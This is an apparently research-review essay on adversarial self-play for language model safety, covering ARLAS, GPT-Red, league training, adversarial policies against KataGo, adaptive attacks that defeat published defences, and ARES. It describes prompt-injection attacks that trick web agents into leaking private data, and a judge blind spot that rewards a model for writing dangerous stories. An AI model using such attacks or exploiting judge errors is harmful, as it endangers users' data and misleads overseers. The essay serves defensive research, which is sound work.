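*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ARLAS, a method designed to train agents against more varied attacks than people can write by hand. ARLAS includes a population of past attackers, which is meant to prevent cyclic learning and make the agent robust to many kinds of attack. The agent carries out tasks on simulated websites while holding invented private data, such as a password. At each step, the attacker adds text to the web page to trick the agent into leaking the data. If the agent leaks it, the attacker gets 1 and the agent gets -1.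 If the agent completes the task, these rewards are reversed. If the agent fails the task without leaking anything, both get -1. This last outcome means the game isn't quite zero-sum, although the paper calls it that, so the guarantee for fictitious play doesn't strictly apply.

Both models first imitate successful examples from larger models, because untrained models rarely succeed at either role. Reinforcement learning then proceeds in rounds. In each of its training episodes, the agent faces an attacker drawn uniformly at random from all the versions saved so far. The attacker trains only against the latest agent. Wang and colleagues chose this asymmetry so that the attacker would look for new attacks instead of repeating ones that work only on outdated agents.

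The arrangement protects the agent against forgetting, but the agent would still keep switching between its two checks in the original two-attack game. Whenever the saved attackers used images more often than forgeries, the agent would check images, and the new attackers would return to forgeries until forgeries became more common. ARLAS therefore relies on the agent being able to learn a defence that covers many attacks at once.

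The researchers made a cross-play matrix from the original models, the models after imitation, and the models after 5, 10 and 15 rounds of reinforcement learning. They used tasks that neither model had trained on and repeated the experiment three times. Later agents leaked data less often and completed more tasks against any fixed attacker, while later attackers succeeded more often against any fixed agent. These results fit steady progress, with no sign that old attacks had started working again.

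The attack success rate also rose along the diagonal, so the attacker was improving faster than the agent. Sampling attackers evenly may have contributed, since by round 15 the newest one supplied only about one in 15 of the agent's episodes. By comparison, AlphaStar's main agents played at least 35% of their games against current opponents.

The variety of attacks also increased during training, but Wang and colleagues measured it over the combined attacks of all the attackers so far. Variety measured this way could rise even if each attacker had narrowed to one kind of attack, as long as the kinds differed between attackers. This may not matter for the agent, because it still trains against all the attackers.

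### Does the population explain ARLAS's results?

To test the effect of the population, the researchers trained a version in which each player met only the latest opponent, then played the final models from every method against each other. The full system produced the strongest attacker and the safest agent. The version without a population also made the agent safer than the original model, but by less. Its results were similar to those of automated red-teaming (ART), in which frozen models write and refine the attacks. Because this comparison used only final models, it doesn't show whether the version without a population cycled during training.

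The researchers also tested the agents on AgentDojo, a separate set of tasks and attacks. The table gives the results for agents based on Gemma3 12B. The researchers adapted SPAG, a self-play method designed for word games, to web tasks.

| Training method | Attack success rate | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| ARLAS without the population | 6.6% | 23.5% |
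| SPAG | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| ART | 6.5% | 25.7% |
| Training on tasks alone | 8.0% | 21.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training against a population is critical to the agent's robustness. In support of this, removing the population from ARLAS raised the attack success rate by 1.2 percentage points and cancelled the improvement over the original model. But SPAG, which trains only against the latest opponent, matched the full system. Its other main difference from ARLAS is its offline learning objective, which uses a stored batch of episodes.

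A population therefore helped in ARLAS's training method, but it wasn't necessary for reaching 5.4% on AgentDojo. SPAG's offline objective may have made its updates more stable, or the population may have corrected a problem specific to ARLAS's objective. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether adding a population to SPAG also helps.

ARLAS beat SPAG on the website tasks, including against the other methods' attackers. This is clearer evidence for the full system, but the cause of the gain is still uncertain because a population gives the agent more varied attacks as well as old ones. A control experiment could be to train the agent against the same number of attackers from separate runs, none of them earlier versions of its current opponent. If that worked equally well, variety would explain the gain better than protection from cycling.

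With Qwen3 14B, ARLAS lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 1.6% to 1.4%. The original model was already resistant, so there was little room for improvement.

### Many defenders in GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red trains one attacker against many defenders. In each episode, the system chooses a defender, a task and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data. The attacker can usually change one tool result or a few unprotected files. It can try several versions of an attack on the defender before submitting one, and an invalid attack earns no reward. The system then updates both players, rewarding the defender for resisting the attack and completing its task. The final training run also included past production models up to GPT-5.5 as opponents.

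In controlled experiments on a smaller set of tasks, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model that wrote attacks without testing them, a frozen model that could test them on the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. The results support training against an opponent that learns, but the experiments didn't compare one defender with many.

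The researchers also played saved attackers against saved defenders. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, including the earliest ones, so the attacker hadn't forgotten how to beat old opponents. The researchers describe the early attackers as poor, which makes a cycle in which old attacks become effective again unlikely. During training, the attack success rate rose when the attacker found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it, but that pattern alone could have come from either cycling or lasting improvement.

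In another experiment, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. When the researchers tried each successful attack on the other eight defenders, it often failed. The attacker had evidently learned to adapt to each target instead of relying on one attack that beat them all. But the experiment had no attacker trained against a single defender for comparison, so we can't tell how much the extra defenders contributed.

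Wallace and colleagues make the most direct claim about populations, but they don't publish the data behind it or give the number of runs or the size of the effect. They report that in preliminary experiments with one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, and that including many defenders encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. They also report that attackers trained without a learning defender did well mainly against their own target and were more likely to collapse. Both observations fit Tava's finding that attacks narrow against a frozen defender.

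### What GPT-5.6's robustness can show

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out entire datasets and all of agentic coding, in which a model works with files and software tools. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every category and 89% in its best category.

In a separate test, GPT-Red attacked successive OpenAI models in new scenarios, with repeated access to each target. Its success rate fell with each generation and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. No attack in a collection written by human red-teamers succeeded against GPT-5.6 either, once the researchers had corrected one grading error. Against attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

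These improvements are large, and some carry over to attacks from outside the training process. But we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using many defenders, because successive OpenAI models differ in many other ways, and earlier versions of GPT-Red had also supplied training attacks since GPT-5.2. A clean comparison would train two copies of the same model, one on attacks from an attacker that had faced many defenders and the other on attacks from an attacker that had faced a single defender.

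GPT-Red hadn't trained against GPT-5.6 either, only against other defenders. It could still adapt an attack by querying the model during the test. An attacker trained specifically against GPT-5.6 might do better, so 4% is not an upper limit on the model's vulnerability.

### What a population costs

Saving copies of a language model takes much less storage if training changes only an adapter. At two bytes per weight, one of La Malfa and colleagues' 250-million-weight adapters takes about 0.5 gigabytes, compared with 28 gigabytes for a full copy of the 14-billion-weight model. Twenty saved attackers would need about 10 gigabytes instead of 560. ARLAS and the 2023 PSRO system both used adapters.

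Training against past opponents requires generating more conversations than ordinary self-play, where a conversation between the two latest models can train both. In ARLAS, most of the agent's episodes involve old attackers, so they provide no training data for the newest attacker. By round 15, giving each player the same amount of data takes nearly twice as many episodes as in self-play.

PSRO requires a separate training run for every member of the population. In the 2023 experiment, each run took about 20,000 three-round dialogues. Fifteen passes with two players therefore took about 600,000 dialogues, not counting those used to fill the payoff table.

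The size of that table grows with the square of the population. If each side starts with one model, 15 passes produce 16 attackers and 16 defenders, or 256 pairs. Telling a success rate of 2% from one of 3% takes about 3,800 attacks per pair, so measuring the whole table that precisely would take almost a million attacks. Sampling opponents evenly avoids these measurements because it needs no table. Prioritised sampling needs some of them, but only the current learner's results against each saved opponent.

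| Method | Models to keep | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | The latest version of each player | None |
| Even sampling of past versions | All saved versions | Separate episodes against old opponents |
| Prioritised sampling | All saved versions | The same, plus up-to-date win rates |
| PSRO | Both populations | A training run for each new member and a full payoff table |
| League | All saved versions and several current learners | Training all the roles at once, plus win rates across the league |

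*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a league's three roles significantly increase training computation. AlphaStar used 32 specialised chips for each of its 12 learners for 44 days, or almost 17,000 chip-days, and saved nearly 900 players. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a first attempt to copy this setup on a smaller scale, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. This smaller league generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and consumed it at 1/30. The attempt fell short of the researchers' aims, so simply shrinking AlphaStar's league may not be enough.

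### What a league for alignment would contain

ARLAS, GPT-Red and the 2023 system each have some parts of a league, but none has all of its roles. ARLAS keeps past attackers but never resets one to search for new weaknesses. GPT-Red has many defenders but one main attacker. In the 2023 system, each new attacker starts afresh against a mixture of saved defenders, much like a league exploiter, but no attacker trains only against the newest defender.

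A full league for language models could have five roles:

- The main defender, which is the product, would train against the latest attacker, a prioritised selection of saved attackers, and old attackers that it can no longer resist. It would also practise ordinary tasks.
- The main attacker would train against both current and past defenders, so that it kept a broad range of attacks.
- Defender exploiters would train only against the current defender, then return to their starting point after the league saved them. This would make the fresh-attacker test a regular part of training.
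- League exploiters would look for attacks that work on most of the saved defenders, which would reveal weaknesses that no version had fixed.
- Refusal exploiters would look for harmless requests that the defender wrongly refuses, so that it couldn't become safe by becoming useless.

AlphaStar's rules would need changes. A 70% win rate is a reasonable threshold in StarCraft, where evenly matched players each win half the time, but an attack that succeeds 10% of the time can be a serious problem for a deployed model. The league could instead save an exploiter whenever it did clearly better than the main attacker. Exploiters would also have to start from a model that can write attacks and doesn't refuse to.

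The judge would need more protection than StarCraft's rules do. An exploiter earns the same reward for triggering a false alarm as for causing a real failure, and if the league saves that exploiter, the main defender will train to avoid something safe. A second judge could review an exploiter's successes, with people checking a sample, before the exploiter joins the league.

The extra roles would be justified only if they helped more than additional ordinary training. Developers could test this by using the same amount of compute for plain self-play, training with past attackers, and a full league, then training new attackers from scratch against each final defender. A fourth run could replace the league's exploiters with the same number of ordinary attackers. If that run produced an equally robust defender, the benefit would come from having more opponents, and the specialised roles would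 be unnecessary.

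## Weaknesses that remain after training has settled

A league can only train its main defender against attacks that some member of the league finds. If every attacker misses a flaw, training can settle with the flaw still in place. Stability describes only how the players change during training, so it doesn't guarantee robustness, which is how well the finished defender does against any attacker, including those that training never produced.

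In the two-attack game with the combined check, training settles on checking for both tricks, and attacks then succeed less than 1% of the time. Suppose a third trick, such as an instruction split across two files, always gets past the combined check. If the attacker would try it only once in a million attacks and the run contains 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that it never comes up. The players would then be at an equilibrium of the game they had explored, and a cross-play matrix would show nothing wrong, even though an attacker who knew the third trick would succeed every time.

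### How a weak player beat KataGo

The clearest real example comes from Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

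Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it alone, as in the fresh-attacker test. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took about 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo against premature passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

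Repeating the attack on the repaired program produced a different adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

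Yet the adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it convincingly, although the adversary was modelling its opponent as a version of KataGo, according to *Human games*, a page of the team's game records. The results are non-transitive, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat almost anyone. By comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that the world's strongest professional received a two-stone head start and extra time to make a match against KataGo roughly even.

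### Non-transitivity without cycling

The resemblance to rock–paper–scissors doesn't mean that KataGo's training went in circles. Self-play had apparently never reached the adversary's strategy, so KataGo got no training against it. The payoffs don't force a cycle here either. KataGo's weakness is narrow, since a player who judges rings correctly can beat the adversary without becoming weaker elsewhere, just as the combined check handles both tricks.

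Wang and colleagues contrast their result with the spinning-top picture, in which games become more transitive as skill increases. That picture is based on measurements from samples of players, and a sample of ordinary Go programs is unlikely to include a specialist that plays badly against everyone except its target.

KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The network may have learned to judge whether a group is safe by counting the empty points around it with a simple method that works in more than 99.9% of cases. Rings are rare in self-play, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a more accurate method. The developer also attributed the weakness to the network's convolutional design. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which makes a large ring hard for them to recognise.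 The developer was more than 70% confident in this general account.

### Attempts to repair the program

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues retrained the adversary, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

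In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. One was nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other was a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the results of attacks trained against each program.

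| Program | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on rings and newer attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine alternating rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
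| Same program and adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The alternating training is especially relevant to language models because its cross-play matrix showed steady progress, with no sign of cycling or forgetting. With enough search, each new KataGo generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and new adversaries generally beat the earlier KataGos. Even so, an adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much training compute. That adversary failed at 4,096 visits, so the training gave KataGo some protection, but the last adversary in the series often won even when KataGo searched much more.

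A weak attacker could also make a defender look safe. Three of the intermediate versions of KataGo seemed unusually robust, but the final adversary beat them too. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the adversaries trained against those three had got stuck during training.

Most of the successful attacks used some kind of ring, and people found the variants no harder to defend against. One attack instead led the December 2023 version to give away two stones that a rule against repeating positions kept it from winning back. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

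The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks weren't the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since an opponent with the same strengths and habits gives a program little reason to explore. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games from 24 openings that already contained rings, the original adversary beat the convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed one 24% of the time. Both networks had learned from human games, so a program can have this weakness even without self-play. Rings may be too rare in both human and self-play games for programs to learn to handle them.

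Ju and colleagues tested only the old adversary, so a newly trained one might do better against the mixed network. KataGo has since adopted transformers as well, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports stronger play with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. But greater strength isn't evidence that the weakness is gone, because KataGo was already superhuman when the first attacks beat it.

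Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. The main obstacle was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. They suggest that attack methods that need less compute, or training with PSRO or DeepNash's learning method, might produce a robust Go program, but they didn't test these ideas.

### Language models against adapted attacks

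Published defences for language models have also failed once attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Human attackers from a competition with over 500 participants succeeded in every case evaluated. In a smaller comparison, an automated attacker succeeded in 69% of cases and people collectively succeeded in all of them, so a fresh automated attacker can miss weaknesses that people find.

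KataGo was strong against almost everyone and had a narrow weakness, whereas some of these defences may never have been strong. Weak tests had hidden a broad vulnerability in defences that only changed the model's instructions. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences.

Three of the 12 defences trained models on existing attacks, and all three failed. Nasr and colleagues point out that, for image classifiers, only training that keeps searching for new attacks has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. This is an argument for self-play over training on a fixed collection of attacks. The limit on robustness also fits the results for AdvGame, which used readable attacks in training and produced models that resisted those much better than unreadable ones.

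Defenders trained by self-play have faced less demanding tests than KataGo, whose weakness researchers found by training a new attacker against the finished system. Paulus and colleagues tried TAP, an automated method that explores many branching versions of a prompt. It succeeded 49% of the time against the original model, 40% against Self-RedTeam and 10% against AdvGame. AdvGame's own trained attacker succeeded 11% of the time against its defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* evaluates its defenders on standard prompt sets. Neither team trained a new attacker against the finished defenders. GPT-5.6 did well on held-out attacks, but GPT-Red hadn't trained against it either.

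An attacker's success during training is also a poor guide to how robust the defender becomes. *PIPETTE* (2026) compares models trained on attacks from two automated attackers, then tests them against three unfamiliar attacks. The attacker that succeeded more often in training produced a safer model in only one setting, where the worst-case success rate was 12.5% instead of 15.0%. These attackers generated their data in advance, but the same problem could arise in self-play if an attacker keeps winning in ways that do little to prepare the defender for other attacks.

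### Mistakes that both players learn from

Adding more attackers can't fix a blind spot in the judge. If the judge fails to recognise dangerous instructions inside a story, it rewards the defender and penalises the attacker whenever the defender writes such a story. Every attacker in the population then learns to avoid prompts that elicit these stories, and the defender learns to keep writing them.

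Training can make an unsafe behaviour much more common if the judge mistakes it for safe. Suppose the original model refuses a certain harmful request 99% of the time and writes a dangerous story 1% of the time. The judge rates both replies as safe, but the story gets an extra 0.5 for usefulness. If the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy under the formula used by Paulus and colleagues writes the story 60% of the time. Training could settle there, and a new attacker scored by the same judge would find no failure. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because automated judges can be unreliable.

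*ARES*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues, presents a method that searches for mistakes in a model and its reward model together. A third model, the Safety Mentor, builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and writes one harmful reply and one safe reply. The model under test then answers the prompt, and a separate language model rates how harmful the answer is, from 0 to 5. The reward model's scores show whether it makes mistakes too.

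| Failure | Model under test | Reward model | What the researchers repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Answers safely | Rates the mentor's harmful reply highly | Reward model |
| Type B | Answers unsafely | Gives the answer a low score | Model |
| Type C | Answers unsafely | Gives the answer a high score | Both |

Ordinary self-play is least able to correct Type C failures, because the reward model encourages them. ARES searches for more of them by changing how often the mentor uses each ingredient. After a successful attack, the weight w of each ingredient becomes

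new w = min( w · (1 + 0.2·h/5 + 0.2·min(s/40, 1)), 0.15 )

where h is the judge's harm rating and s is the reward model's score. An answer with the highest harm rating and a reward score of at least 40 raises the weight by 40%, up to the cap of 0.15. The system then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

The researchers repair the reward model first because it supplies the reward for retraining the other model. They mix in ordinary helpfulness data and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to limit unnecessary refusals.

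Tests of the method used Qwen3-1.7B with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The next table gives the share of replies the judge rated completely safe and the share of harmless requests the model wrongly refused. The middle column is for a model that went through the same two repairs with a large public safety dataset.

| Test | Before safety training | Public safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
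| RedTeam, safe replies | 28% | 67% | 96% |
| HarmBench, safe replies | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Repairing only the model, using ARES's prompts and the original reward model, gave 86% safe replies on HarmBench. The full method, which also repairs the reward model, used 4,000 samples rather than 3,000 prompts, but it had already reached 91% with 2,000 samples. The amount of data therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference, which supports repairing both models.

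A second round of red-teaming found failures in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 63.5% in the first. This is a large improvement against ARES's own kind of attack, but the second round did not use an independently trained attacker. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge limits what the method can find. The method will miss any blind spot that the judge shares with the reward model.

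Three security researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. But these replies came from the search for failures, before the repaired model could learn new behaviour. Liang and colleagues argue that the final training isn't circular because it uses the repaired reward model instead of the judge. This removes the direct incentive to fool the judge, but mistakes that the judge and the reward model share can still go undetected. In longer self-play, people would need to keep reviewing replies that every automated judge rates as safe.

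### How far the comparison with Go extends

Language models have some advantages over a Go program such as KataGo. They can refuse a doubtful request, whereas KataGo has to keep playing and can lose the whole game by losing one group. Developers can also monitor a deployed model and patch it when an attack appears. KataGo's patches made new attacks harder but didn't stop them, so patching works best when developers can find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers find new ones.

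Other safeguards can limit the damage even if an attack fools the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences for software agents against an attacker that adapts to each one. The strongest were CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict where the information in an agent's actions may come from. Such a system could, for example, require an email's recipient to come from the user's request, not a web page. An attacker can keep rewording a malicious instruction until a detector misses it, but rewording doesn't change its source. These restrictions offer less protection when the harm lies in the reply itself, as with instructions for making a weapon.

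Language models are harder to protect than Go programs in other ways. Go has a limited set of legal moves and fixed rules for deciding who won, and a Go program doesn't have to trade ordinary skill for robustness. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because these conditions should make robustness easier to achieve. A language model accepts almost any text, and its training often depends on a fallible judge.

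An attacker may also need only one success. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but repetition still helps the attacker, as X-Teaming's repeated attempts against DACE's defender showed. Limiting the number of attempts would help, though attackers can practise on another model first. Without further training, the adversary developed against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs.
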